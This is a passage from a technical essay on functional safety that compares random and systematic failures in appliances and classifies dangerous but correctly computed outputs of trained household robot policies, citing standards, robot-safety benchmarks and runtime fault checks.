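A larger recall is harder to interpret. CPSC's *Samsung Recalls Top Load Washing Machines Due to Fire Hazard* covers about 663,500 machines that could short-circuit and overheat. According to 6abc's *Samsung recalls more than 660,000 washing machines after fire hazard reports*, Samsung had received 51 reports of smoking, melting, overheating or fire. Ten of these involved property damage, and three customers reported injuries from smoke inhalation.

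The remedy was again a software update, which Samsung's *Important Software Update Instructions for Recall of Certain Top-Load Washers* describes as addressing possible overheating in the control panel. The original software may not have been wrong, since new software can sometimes compensate for a weakness in the electronics, for example by switching off a circuit before it gets too hot.

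## Cases that are hard to call random or systematic

Specialists disagree even about failures with simpler causes than the Samsung recall. In a survey described in exida's *Random vs. systematic*, 54 people labelled 16 example failures as random, systematic or end-of-life, and they did not all agree on any of them. exida gives no breakdown of the votes, so the disagreement may have been slight in some cases.

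### Wear, bad batches and interference

A relay's contacts erode a little each time it switches a heater, so its maker can predict the average life well. Suppose a type of relay lasts 100,000 switching operations on average, and an oven needs 60,000 in its lifetime. If one relay fails after 50,000, that is a random hardware failure, because its contacts degraded and nobody could have predicted that this particular relay would fail early. Knowing the average doesn't change this, because the definition concerns when a particular unit fails.

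In an oven that needs 300,000 operations, the same relay causes a systematic failure. Almost every oven of that design will fail, and a replacement relay of the same type will wear out too. Analog Devices' *Are All Random Failures Systematic?* treats choosing a component that wears out in normal service as a systematic cause. Schäbe (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure*, describes such cases as a design error that activates a random failure mechanism. For example, an undersized mechanical part breaks from fatigue at a time that varies from part to part, but a stronger part would not have broken this way.

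Suppose a chip factory makes one batch with insulation that is too thin. The chips pass their final test and go into 5,000 ovens, where memory bits start to stick after months instead of decades. This fault is systematic because the manufacturing process put it into every chip in the batch, including any used as replacements. The chips still fail at scattered times because each one degrades at a different rate.

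An isolated flaw in one chip is harder to classify. exida's *Most failures are systematic not* counts material defects and random failures in manufacturing as random, while Analog Devices points out that one could blame a missing screening test, which would make them systematic. Random seems the better label if the manufacturing process is otherwise sound. The oven's periodic memory test can catch the stuck bit whether the fault is systematic or random, but the manufacturer has to recall 5,000 ovens if it is systematic and repair only one if it is random.

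Faults caused by electrical interference can also be hard to classify. On a board without a filter, voltage spikes from a washing machine's motor occasionally flip a bit. *Random Hardware Faults* includes electrical noise and power disruptions among the causes of random faults, and nobody can predict which spike will flip a bit. But if the designers should have allowed for spikes of that size, the failure is systematic, because every board of that design is vulnerable and adding a filter solves the problem. By contrast, a neutron that flips a bit on a well-designed board causes a random hardware fault.

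### How a fixed bug acquires a probability

Suppose a washing machine's program runs in a one-second cycle, and a coding mistake makes it ignore the stop button during the same two milliseconds of each cycle, while it updates a variable. Engineers call this kind of mistake a race condition, because the result depends on which of two events comes first. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) uses a race condition as an example of a systematic software failure.

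Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, show how to give such a program a failure probability. They define a function Corr(d) that equals 1 if the program's output is correct for input d and 0 if it is incorrect. The function depends on d alone, and this is their mathematical expression of the fact that software failures are systematic. Chance enters through Pr(d), the probability that input d occurs. The probability of failure is the total probability of the failing inputs:

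p = Σ Pr(d) × [1 − Corr(d)]

In the washing machine, d is the millisecond of the cycle in which someone presses the button, from 0 to 999. Say the failing inputs are 412 and 413. People press the button without regard to the cycle, so each value of d has a probability of 1/1,000:

p = 1/1,000 + 1/1,000 = 0.002

A household that presses the button 50 times a year has a 1 − 0.998⁵⁰ chance, or about 9.5%, of losing at least one press that year. Across 1,000 such households, the machines fail to register about 100 presses a year. The fault is systematic, because a press at millisecond 412 fails every time on every machine, and correcting the program removes the fault from all of them. It looks random to a repair technician who presses the button a few times and sees it work.

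If a factory rig always presses the button at the start of the cycle, p is zero for the rig, and a million successful presses provide no evidence about millisecond 412. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore require the future distribution of inputs to be identical to the one in the test records, not just "similar". In their example, a certain combination of inputs switches a program into a maintenance mode, where it stops doing its normal job. If that combination never occurred in the records but sometimes occurs in the new application, a long failure-free history gives false assurance. They also require that whoever kept the records noticed every failure.

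IEC 61508 makes little use of probabilities of systematic failure. Ladkin and Littlewood find it odd that the standard sets a numerical target for a safety function but does not require anyone to demonstrate that the software meets its share of that target. Developers instead follow recommended methods to obtain a grade for the software called systematic capability. In a message quoted by Olwen (2020), Ladkin says that the standard deliberately ignores these probabilities and that the subject is controversial. In reply, Olwen calls the standard's solution "fudged".

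Schäbe, writing only about hardware, agrees that systematic failures appear at random times, because the conditions that trigger them do. But he says that no one knows how to model these failures with probabilities, and that in some cases no such model can work. For example, equipment without protection against the high voltage of a railway's traction supply fails at once when exposed to it, whatever its failure rate in the laboratory. Ladkin and Littlewood's method also stops working when conditions change, so their position and Schäbe's conflict less than they seem to. A probability of systematic failure is meaningful where the inputs are stable and well recorded, which is hard to achieve for an appliance in a home.

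### Whether the distinction is real

Some engineers doubt that any failure is truly random. Analog Devices argues that if a metal track in a chip breaks, a wider track or denser metal at that spot might have prevented it, so the failure looks like a design error. The same reasoning applies to measurement noise. A distance-measuring camera whose readings scatter by 10 millimetres will sometimes misjudge an object's position, and engineers can calculate how often. A camera with half the scatter could have eliminated these errors, even though they seem purely random. Analog Devices raises the possibility that "random" just describes failures that would take an "unpalatable design change" to remove.

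In *IEC 61511 is Wrong About Systematic Failures*, a paper on the functional safety standard for process plants such as refineries, Thomas calls the division between random and systematic failures largely subjective. He describes a device with a temperature limit of 150 °F that fails on a day when it reaches 145 °F. One engineer could call this random because the device was within its limit, and another could call it systematic because the specification left too little margin. Thomas also shows that systematic causes differ in when they produce failures. An undersized actuator fails every time it has to close its valve against full pressure, while poor frost protection causes failures only at unpredictable times.

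In a passage quoted in Thomas's *Software Heresy*, Hobbs, a software safety specialist at BlackBerry QNX, calls it "extremely naive" to assume that all software failures are systematic. On a modern multicore processor, tasks interleave differently from run to run, and a failure can be random for all practical purposes. If such a failure is still called systematic because it has an underlying cause, he argues, then by the same reasoning no hardware failure is random.

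Analysts leave systematic failures out of the failure rates they publish for hardware, so how they label failures affects those rates. exida has seen rates for the same type of product differ by a factor of a hundred, and found that one study with few recorded failures had classified many possible failures as systematic. It warns that such excuses would eventually make every failure systematic. Another exida article, Gandy's *Random versus systematic faults*, recommends recording each failure as random until someone proves otherwise. Analog Devices questions a bias in that direction because a systematic fault affects every unit, which makes it more dangerous.

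Under IEC 61508, a failure is systematic if *only* a design change can eliminate it. This is a narrower category than failures that a design change could have prevented, which, as the sceptics rightly say, includes most failures. Fitting an identical new relay makes an oven with a worn one work normally for years, whereas a new circuit board does not fix a washing machine that has 99 in its program in place of 90. Some cases, like the device at 145 °F, remain arguable. In those cases, it is sensible to count the failure in the hardware rate and also look for a design fix, so that neither label is used as a reason to ignore it.

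### Policies whose output varies

A trained policy can behave differently on two attempts at what looks like the same task. Suppose the robot arm carries the mug over the child on 3 attempts out of 100, with the child, table and mug in exactly the same places each time. The IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* reproduces an ISO definition under which systematic failures occur with a probability of 1 "when some conditions are met". On a quick reading, a failure that happens 3% of the time in one scene is not systematic.

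The variation is often deliberate. Diffusion and flow-matching policies, two common types, start with a list of random numbers, called noise, and refine it in steps into a movement that suits the camera image. They usually draw new noise for every action. *Retriever* (2026), which describes a framework for robot software, points out that such a policy is still a deterministic function if the noise counts as an input. In the earlier notation, the command becomes a = f(o, ε; w), where ε is the noise, so the same image, noise and weights give the same command. In the mug example, 3% of the noise lists produce a path over the child, and each of those does so every time. The noise is therefore one of the "conditions" in the ISO definition, as the millisecond was in the stop-button example.

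Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, tested policies that use the same noise for every action. They left the weights unchanged, tried many sets of noise values and kept the one that gave the best results. This improved performance on 46 of 51 tasks, by as much as 79 percentage points in simulation. The results show that a design decision can change a policy's failure rate while the hardware and the weights stay the same. They are not evidence that fixed noise makes a robot safer, because the researchers selected the noise for success at the task.

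Programs usually produce the noise with a pseudorandom generator, which calculates a long sequence of numbers from a starting value, the seed. An engineer can replay a dangerous movement exactly if the robot records its seed, but not if the seed comes from something nobody records, such as the time of day in microseconds. Ladkin and Littlewood mention that the Linux operating system leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to provide a seed. The leftover contents are unpredictable, but the memory is sound and does what the developers intended.

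Results can also differ because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In a common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the format cannot hold the extra 1 next to such a large number, while subtracting first and then adding the 1 gives 1. A graphics processor (GPU), which runs most large neural networks, splits a long sum among many parallel units, and how it splits the sum determines the order of the additions.

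According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), repeated runs on a single device usually agree, but different GPU designs may add numbers in different orders. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) describes how results can also vary with the other requests a GPU is processing in the same batch. A home robot whose policy ran in a data centre could therefore receive slightly different commands depending on how busy the service was. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) found that these deviations follow patterns set by the method of calculation and are "not purely random".

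The deviations are usually tiny, but they can change which of two nearly equal options is chosen. *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (2026) describes a system that assigns each frame of robot data to one of a set of action codes. Between two types of GPU, 2.5% to 8% of 10,240 assignments differed. Neither GPU was defective, and both followed the program. The program does not specify the order of addition, so a GPU can follow it exactly and still produce any of several slightly different results. Developers can remove the variation by choosing routines that always add in the same order.

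On a real arm, these effects are hard to separate from changes in the surroundings. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), one diffusion policy succeeded in 7 of 10 trials and, six days later, in 2 of 10. Even if nothing had changed, two sets of ten trials would differ by at least this much about 4% of the time. An engineer investigating a dangerous movement may therefore have to settle for reproducing how often it occurs. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) counts this kind of statistical agreement as the loosest of four levels of reproducibility. The strictest is bit-for-bit agreement.

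### Error rates and the hardware budget

Because a trained policy has a measurable error rate, some engineers propose treating its errors like hardware failures. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) argues that an AI system behaves probabilistically and that its failures should count toward the limit on dangerous random failures. In the paper's example, a safety function at SIL 1, the lowest level, may fail on at most 10% of demands. The paper allots 5% to the hardware and 5% to the algorithm. Half of the algorithm's share covers wrong decisions, and the other half covers the risk that limited training data gave misleading estimates.

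A common budget makes sense for the total risk, since a scald is equally bad whatever caused it. But it can lead engineers to apply the mathematics of independent component failures to errors that tend to occur together. An example in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how much this can matter. A neural network checks images from a taxiing aircraft for "No Entry" signs, and the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of 12 images. If the network has a 10% chance of missing the sign in each image, independently of the other images, the system misses it about once in 20,000 encounters.

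But successive images of a sign are similar, and the network always gives the same answer to the same image. In the extreme case, if the network misses a sign in one image, it misses it in all 12, and the system misses one sign in ten. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent. He uses the simple model only to set requirements, and says that engineers must test the system against them with realistic sequences. He also counts the network's errors as insufficient performance, separately from random hardware failures. Khlaaf objects more broadly to measuring software through random failures, because this does little to uncover the design problems behind them.

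An engineer cannot tell what kind of failure has occurred from variation or an error rate alone. A permanently stuck bit in one robot's stored weights might make it fail in the same scene every time, but this is still a random hardware fault, and sound memory holding the correct weights would fix it. A better test is to imagine a second robot with sound components and the same program and weights, given the same sensor readings, the same noise and the same order of addition. If the second robot also fails, the hardware is not the cause. If it behaves correctly, the first robot has suffered some physical degradation or disturbance, and the engineer must still check whether the design or manufacturing process made that likely, as with the missing filter or the thin insulation.

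In the mug example, the second arm would take the same path over the child. The dangerous command is therefore not a random hardware failure, whether the policy produces it every time or 3 times in 100. A new processor or memory chip would not prevent it, so the manufacturer would have to change the weights, how the policy samples its noise, or another part of the design.

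## How to classify a dangerous output from a trained policy on sound hardware

For that camera image, the stored program and weights prescribe the command that takes the mug over the child, and no hardware fault is involved. Engineers could call the command a systematic fault, a functional insufficiency (a term from a road-vehicle standard) or no fault at all. The choice affects which standard applies and whose work has to change.

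### Unsafe behaviour without broken hardware

Two studies from 2026 measured how often trained policies break safety rules during household tasks. Both tested vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements.

In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 200 simulated tasks, such as taking a cup from a crowded table or putting an object in a drawer. Each task had safety rules separate from its goal. Some rules forbade an event outright, such as toppling an object, and others set an order, such as closing a jar before lifting it. The instructions were ordinary, with no attempt to trick the robot. A program checked every step against the rules, using the simulator's exact record of positions and contacts.

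Four policies received further training on demonstrations that completed the task without breaking a rule. In scenes like those in the training data, they still broke a rule in 21% to 42% of the runs in which the arm touched a relevant object. Among the runs that achieved the goal, 6% to 21% broke a rule. The researchers counted runs with contact separately because a robot that does nothing breaks no rules. Without the further training, three policies broke no rule in 78% to 83% of runs, but in at least half of those runs the arm never touched a relevant object.

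A simulated arm has no joints to wear out or wires to break, so a hardware fault in the robot cannot explain these results. Peng and colleagues also ran three of the policies on a real arm 360 times, and an operator judged 123 runs unsafe. In the tabletop task, two of the policies broke no rule in 60 runs with the objects in their original arrangement. When the researchers changed the look of the target object or moved the objects, the same two policies broke a rule in 37 of 60 runs. A worn joint or a stuck memory bit would probably have caused the policies to break rules in the original arrangement too.

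*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added physical limits, such as a maximum contact force of 200 newtons, to existing simulated tasks. Objects that the robot had no reason to move could shift by at most 5 millimetres. Nine policies attempted 18 kinds of kitchen task, and 38% to 56% of each policy's successful runs broke at least one limit. The researchers also tested a low-cost real arm that put packages in a box, and judged two of the limits from video. In 4 of the arm's 26 successful runs, the package slipped or fell from the gripper too early but still ended up in the box.

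These figures depend on how the researchers defined a violation. Pushing a salt shaker 6 millimetres counts as one but will rarely hurt anyone. The simulated kitchens also contained no people, so the results don't estimate how often a policy would carry hot water over a child. They are still good evidence that household policies can often violate safety rules when the hardware is working correctly.

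### Random hardware fault

When a trained policy produces a dangerous output on sound hardware, no component has degraded or been disturbed, and a second sound robot with the same weights would break the rules just as often. This counts against classifying the output as a random hardware fault. The best argument for that classification is that a policy, like a relay, has a failure rate, and an engineer can add both rates to the total risk.

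In the "No Entry" example, Pai assumes a working, calibrated camera and still has to allow for the network's errors. If engineers classified such errors as random hardware faults, they would try to fix them with better components and more self-tests, neither of which would change the policy's output.

### Systematic fault

IEC 61508 has only two categories of failure, so one that is not random must be systematic. The dangerous command also seems to meet the definition of a systematic failure. It has a definite cause, the weights, and every robot with the same weights will produce it under the same conditions. Only a change to the design, such as retraining, will remove it.

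An experiment on a real arm supports the last point. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a policy only on safe tasks, then gave it dangerous instructions that required almost the same movements, such as inserting an object into an electrical outlet or making a dangerous handover to a baby. They used harmless stand-ins, including a soft mannequin for the baby. In 100 trials of each instruction, the policy carried out the dangerous ones 39.6% of the time on average and the safe ones 46.0%.

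The researchers then trained another version with an equal number of added examples in which the robot starts a dangerous task but withdraws before doing harm. This version carried out the dangerous instructions in 0.4% of trials and the safe ones in 47.4%. The two versions used the same type of arm and network design but differed in their training data and the resulting weights.

The experiment only partly matches the mug example, because its instruction was itself dangerous, whereas asking for a hot drink is harmless and the danger comes from the path. Fan and colleagues' retraining is closer in this respect. They collected pairs of successful runs from the same starting position, one safe and one unsafe, and trained a policy to prefer the safe one. The share of its runs that stayed within every limit rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three trainings.

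In both experiments, retraining made the unsafe behaviour rarer without eliminating it. A programmer who corrects 99 to 90 removes that fault from every machine. Retraining changes many weights at once, and in Chen and colleagues' simulations some failures remained, mostly where the safe and dangerous instructions were very similar. The word "eliminated" in IEC 61508's definition therefore describes correcting a wrong number better than it describes retraining a policy.

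The word "fault" is also open to objection, because a fault is an abnormal condition and so requires a norm. The washing machine with 99 in its program is faulty because its specification has 90. A trained policy may have no such norm for the situation in which it fails. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) lists the use of training data in place of a detailed specification among the new problems for safety engineers. He considers it infeasible, except in trivial applications, to specify the correct output for every input. Engineers also cannot find the defect by inspecting the weights, because no single weight is "wrong".

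But a manufacturer can write a general rule without specifying every output. "Never carry hot liquid over a person" applies to any mug, table or child. Peng and colleagues wrote rules like this for 200 tasks without prescribing the arm's movements. If the manufacturer never wrote the rule, the omission can be the fault, because IEC 61508 recognises human error in the safety requirements as a cause of systematic failure. The objection is still serious for testing, because testers may have nothing to compare the policy with before an accident.

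### Functional insufficiency

In the car industry, ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, whether the cause is a random hardware fault or a systematic one. A separate standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers hazards that can arise when nothing is broken. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, 2026) shows why developers of neural networks turn to ISO 21448. Of the five limitations in the paper's table, ISO 26262 covers none and ISO 21448 covers several, including poor generalization, which is bad performance on inputs unlike the training data.

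The standard calls the cause of such a hazard a functional insufficiency. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, describe two kinds. One is an insufficiency of specification, where the function is unsafe in some situation even if the product carries it out exactly as written. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) gives the example of a remotely driven car that brakes suddenly whenever it loses its connection. The car does what its designers specified, but the vehicle behind may run into it.

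With a performance insufficiency, the specification may be adequate, but the technology cannot fully meet it. For example, a radar may detect other cars poorly through heavy spray. Either kind of insufficiency may go unnoticed until a triggering condition exposes it, such as the spray or the car following close behind. In Peng and colleagues' tests on the real arm, the objects' new appearance or position was a triggering condition.

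Burton applies these ideas to machine learning by adapting the chain from fault to error to failure. Limitations in the training data or the network's design leave the model with an insufficiency. When a triggering condition occurs in the input, the model produces an erroneous output. A later processing step, such as a plausibility check, may catch or correct it. The failure occurs if it doesn't and the system acts unsafely. Faults in the hardware or software that runs the model are outside this chain, and Burton leaves them to IEC 61508 and ISO 26262.

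Suppose the people who demonstrated the mug task always worked at an empty table, so the policy never learned to go around anyone. That missing behavior is the insufficiency. The child's presence is the triggering condition, and the path over the child is the erroneous output. If nothing stops the arm, the robot carries the water over the child.

Burton also gives a formal version of what such a system has to achieve:

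for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Here M(i) is the system's output for input i. A(i) means that the input meets certain assumptions, and G is a guarantee that the output must then satisfy. For the robot, the assumption could be that the camera has a clear view of the table, and the guarantee could be that hot liquid does not pass over a person. The policy may choose any path that satisfies the guarantee.

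Nobody can prove this for every possible camera image, so Burton replaces it with a probability:

P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ AC

AC, the acceptance criterion, is the lowest probability the manufacturer will tolerate. Each input is weighted by how often it occurs, as in Ladkin and Littlewood's formula for ordinary software.

Suppose someone sits between the arm and its destination in 5% of requests for a hot drink. The policy carries the drink over that person in 3% of these cases and never breaks the guarantee otherwise. It therefore breaks the guarantee in 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015 of all requests and keeps it with a probability of 0.9985. If the criterion is at least 0.999, the policy is unacceptable. In a home where someone sits there in only 2% of requests, the probability is 0.9994 and the same policy is acceptable. Burton warns that engineers can never perfectly know the true distribution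 of inputs in a complex setting such as road traffic, so a measured failure rate is only an approximation.

Insufficiencies need a separate category mainly because they require different work. Developers can find many ordinary faults by comparing the product with its specification, but to find an insufficiency they have to look for situations that nobody considered. Patel and colleagues explain that under ISO 21448, developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then try to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. The child at the table is an unknown hazardous scenario until someone thinks of it, after which the developers can test it and change the function.

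*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the separation because manufacturers have to keep two sets of safety work consistent. ISO 21448 justifies the separation by the need for different measures. The paper also finds ISO 21448 vague on how to turn a risk limit for the whole vehicle into a performance requirement for one component. A home robot's manufacturer would have the same difficulty turning a limit on scalds per million homes into an error rate for the policy.

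The boundary can also be unclear. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) assigns sensor problems to ISO 26262 or ISO 21448 by their root cause, and finds that some, such as a sensor losing its calibration as it ages, could belong to either. Another case involves both standards, because a lens cracks, which is a hardware fault, and moisture then condenses inside it.

For appliances, the larger problem is that ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles. IEC 61508 divides failures into random hardware failures and systematic failures, so a failure caused by an insufficiency counts as systematic. Burton's chain also puts the insufficiency where the older chain has a fault. Outside the car industry, it therefore makes sense to treat "functional insufficiency" as a more precise description of some systematic faults. Developers can learn from this term, but not from "systematic",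 that they should look for triggering conditions.

### No fault

On this view, the policy did what its developers built it to do, which was to reproduce the demonstrations as closely as possible. If every demonstration took the shortest path across an empty table, the shortest path is a reasonable result. The mistake was either in the hazard analysis, where nobody listed a person under the path of the mug, or in the decision to have a robot arm carry boiling water across a table where people sit.

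Some of Fan and colleagues' results support this. For each of 58 tasks that at least three policies could complete, they identified the policy that broke a limit in the smallest share of its successful runs. In 26 tasks, even this policy broke a limit in some of its successful runs, and in four tasks it did so in more than half. When moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every policy broke a limit in every successful run. They conclude that the problem may lie in the task as posed, but they do not claim that the violations were unavoidable.

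The rules also have to suit the task. Fan and colleagues normally limit how far a robot may tilt an object, but they drop this limit for putting a bottle in a wine rack, which requires tilting the bottle. If a rule forbids what the task requires, breaking it is not evidence that the policy is defective.

In the other 32 tasks, however, at least one policy succeeded without breaking any limit. Those tasks could therefore be done within the limits, and the other policies' violations stemmed at least partly from how their developers had built or trained them. Chen and colleagues also reduced dangerous behaviour a hundredfold without changing the tasks or instructions.

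The argument also relies on a narrow idea of what the developers built the policy to do. The training program's goal is to reproduce the demonstrations, but the robot's purpose is to bring someone a drink without hurting anyone, and it failed to do that. Blaming the hazard analysis doesn't remove the fault either, because hazard analysis is part of development, and a mistake in it can cause a systematic failure, as the mistakes in Ariane 5's specification did.

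### Two meanings of "required function"

The supporters of these answers disagree about what the robot was required to do, though they can agree on everything that happened in the kitchen. Both "fault" and "failure" depend on a required function, which can mean either what the manufacturer wrote down or behaviour that is safe for the people around the robot.

The table below applies both meanings to the mug passing over the child, under three possible versions of the manufacturer's requirements. Every failure in the table is systematic.

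| What the manufacturer wrote | If the written specification decides | If safe behaviour decides | In the terms of ISO 21448 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the drink to the person who asked | No failure | Failure, due to a fault in the requirements | Insufficiency of specification |
| The same, and never carry hot liquid over a person | Failure, due to a fault in the policy's design or training | Failure, due to the same fault | Performance insufficiency |
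| The same, but allow it in up to 1 of every 1,000 requests | No failure if the policy stays within the limit | Failure each time it happens | Performance insufficiency, with a risk the manufacturer accepts |

In the first row, people who judge by the written specification will say there was no fault, and people who judge by safe behaviour will say there was a systematic fault. In the second row, both groups agree. A manufacturer can therefore settle much of the dispute in advance by writing the rule down.

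The third row is likely to be common for trained policies, because Burton's acceptance criterion is a requirement of this form. With the figures from the earlier example, the policy breaks the limit in the first home (1.5 per 1,000 requests) but not in the quieter one (0.6 per 1,000). If the water spills on a child in the quieter home, the robot has still met its specification.

Whether the appliance behaved safely is a better test of whether something went wrong than whether it met its written requirements. This test agrees with Avizienis, Laprie and Randell's wider definition of failure, and it prevents a manufacturer from reducing what counts as a failure by writing fewer requirements. By this test, the dangerous command in the mug example leads to a systematic failure whatever requirements the manufacturer wrote, and ISO 21448's terms help to locate the cause.

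"Safe behaviour" is too vague for testing a robot before sale, though. A mug could pass directly over the child, 10 centimetres to one side or half a metre away, and someone has to decide which of these paths is acceptable. Fan and colleagues had this difficulty when adding a limit on twisting loads. They programmed the limit quickly and applied it to 600 recorded runs in 1.3 seconds, but they found no good justification for the number they had chosen, so they left the limit out of their scores.

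### Current standards and drafts

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is the main international guidance on these questions. It repeats IEC 61508's definition of a systematic failure and keeps the division into random hardware faults and systematic faults. Because it treats learned functions as driven less by specifications and more by data, it extends the list of measures against systematic failures. It lists the "non-existence of an a priori specification" among the problems for testers. A note refers readers to ISO 21448 for performance limitations. As a technical report, TR 5469 sets no requirements.

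TR 5469 classifies AI in two ways. The first is the usage level, which depends on what the AI does. Level A1 covers AI that can make decisions automatically within a safety-relevant system. At the other end, level D covers AI that is outside the safety function and separated from it well enough that it cannot affect it. If the robot's policy is the only thing keeping hot water away from the child, it is at A1. If a separate safety function limits where the arm can go and the policy cannot interfere with it, the same policy could be at level D.

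The second is the technology class, which depends on how well developers can show that the AI has the necessary safety properties. Class I is for AI that developers can build and review using existing functional safety standards. Large trained policies are unlikely to qualify because those standards rely on specifications that these policies usually lack.

The third edition of IEC 61508 adopts these classes under the name "software technology class". A 2025 draft of its first part, published for comment, applies the standard to Class I software, and to Class II only in combination with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft does not include Class III in this part of its scope. According to a note, safety integrity levels can apply to the hardware that runs software of any of the three classes. A manufacturer could therefore obtain a level for the processor that computes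 the dangerous command, even if the standard offered no way to assess the policy that produces it.

The IEC has not yet published the third edition, and its final wording may differ from the 2025 draft. According to the summary of changes, the edition leaves most of the detail on AI to outside guidance.

TS 22440 is also unfinished. Its first part will contain requirements for AI within safety functions and for conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. Manufacturers are to use this part together with the functional safety standards that already apply to their products, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from DIN, the German standards institute. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, will give examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.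 Until ISO and IEC finish the series, manufacturers of Class II software will lack part of what they are expected to use under the new IEC 61508.

In the editions that VDE applied in 2025, neither Annex H of IEC 60730-1 nor Annex R of IEC 60335-1 has a class for learned software or a term for a function that performs too poorly even though nothing is broken. The newer editions may differ. An appliance manufacturer using the older editions would have to treat the policy's dangerous command as a systematic fault or argue that it is not a fault.

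This could change, because the appliance standards draw on IEC 61508. In February 2025, IEC circulated a draft of Part 4, which defines the software technology classes. Its cover lists the technical committees for household appliances (TC 61) and automatic controls (TC 72) among the interested committees, but this does not oblige either to adopt the classes.

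## Why checks on the computation miss a faithfully computed danger

A washing machine's self-tests can stop the machine when a memory bit sticks. However many such tests the robot arm in the mug example had, they would not stop it from carrying hot water over a child, because they check whether the robot computed its command correctly, and it did.

### The argument and its premises

Let f be the policy, θ the weights that the manufacturer released, and x the complete input for one command, meaning the camera image, the joint angles and any random noise. The correct command is then f(x; θ). The argument has three premises:

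1. The check compares the robot's computation with the correct execution of f(x; θ), and with nothing else.
2. A correct execution raises no alarm.
3. The robot executed f(x; θ) correctly.

The check therefore raises no alarm. None of the premises refers to the danger of the command, so the conclusion is the same whether the path goes around the child or over the child. Strictly, the conclusion needs only two premises, that correct executions raise no alarm and that this execution was correct. The premise about the reference explains why a dangerous command should be no exception.

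Correct executions sometimes raise alarms because computers round numbers. The matrix checksum, for example, is a common check on the multiplications in a neural network. Suppose a layer multiplies the inputs (2, 3) by a table of weights with the rows (1, 4) and (5, 2). The result is (17, 14), which adds up to 31. To check this total, the checksum first adds up each row of weights, giving 5 and 7, and then calculates 2 × 5 + 3 × 7 = 31. A fault in the multiplication would probably make the two totals differ. But with large tables and rounded numbers, they differ slightly even on sound hardware, so engineers have to allow a tolerance.

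Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured about 80 million such differences in error-free calculations with 16-bit numbers. From these he extrapolated a tolerance at which one matrix multiplication in a million would cause a false alarm. At that rate, a policy that needed 1,000 multiplications per command and issued ten commands a second would still trigger a false alarm about every 100 seconds. *FT-Transformer* (2025) reports a false alarm rate of 5.9% for one of its checks, at a setting that detected about 97.2% of injected faults. Khosla points out that the two totals agree exactly in whole-number arithmetic, which removes the problem.

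A false alarm could stop the arm before it reached the child, but only by luck. Rounding errors depend on the numbers in the calculation and do not indicate whether anyone is under the mug.

Another check, repeated inference, computes the command twice and compares the results. It works only if both runs use the same input. In *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026), robot policies with unchanged weights and the same random seeds behaved differently from run to run. The outcome differed in 38% of paired attempts at one task, and in 45% to 58% in a companion study. The companion study found that even the first camera images differed within pairs, though it did not isolate the cause. A repeated-inference check therefore has to save and reuse the image and the noise, and perform the additions in the same order. Comparing two whole attempts at a task would often raise false alarms on sound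 hardware.

A hardware fault can produce an ordinary-looking output, so each case needs evidence that the robot executed the policy correctly. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (2026), Memon, Graczyk and colleagues exposed a chip running an image classifier to a proton beam. In one event, the chip misclassified 39 inputs in a row, each time naming a class to which none of the ten test images belonged, while still answering at its normal pace. An engineer who sees the robot pass a mug over a child therefore has to rule out a hardware fault, for instance by recomputing the command from the recorded input on fault-free hardware.

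The premise can also be true when a component outside the computer is broken. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han et al., 2026) gave two robot policies black or frozen camera images. Frozen images led to more extreme joint movements, and images that went black after the gripper had closed could make the arm drop more objects. When the camera freezes, the computer can still execute f(x; θ) perfectly, but x includes an old image. A test of the computation will find nothing wrong, so the manufacturer needs to test the camera to find this fault.

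### Checks that use normal behaviour as the reference

Some checks do not satisfy the premise about the reference. *TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) describes a monitor that records eight quantities each time a network processes an input, including the input's average value, the largest signal in one layer and the network's confidence in its answer. The monitor raises a flag if any of the eight falls outside the range found in error-free runs. It therefore compares each run with normal behaviour rather than with correct execution.

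Sateesan and Dushku tested the monitor on a small classifier for pictures of animals and vehicles, where the monitor's false alarm rate was about 1%. When they gave the intact classifier unfamiliar pictures of house numbers, the monitor flagged 13.6% of them. The classifier had computed all these outputs correctly, so a runtime check can sometimes flag a faithfully computed output.

How often the monitor flags damaged pictures depends on which quantities it records. It flagged 76.2% of pictures with a severe loss of contrast, because one of its eight quantities measures the spread of the input values. It flagged 15.3% of pictures with fog and less than 6% for every other kind of damage.

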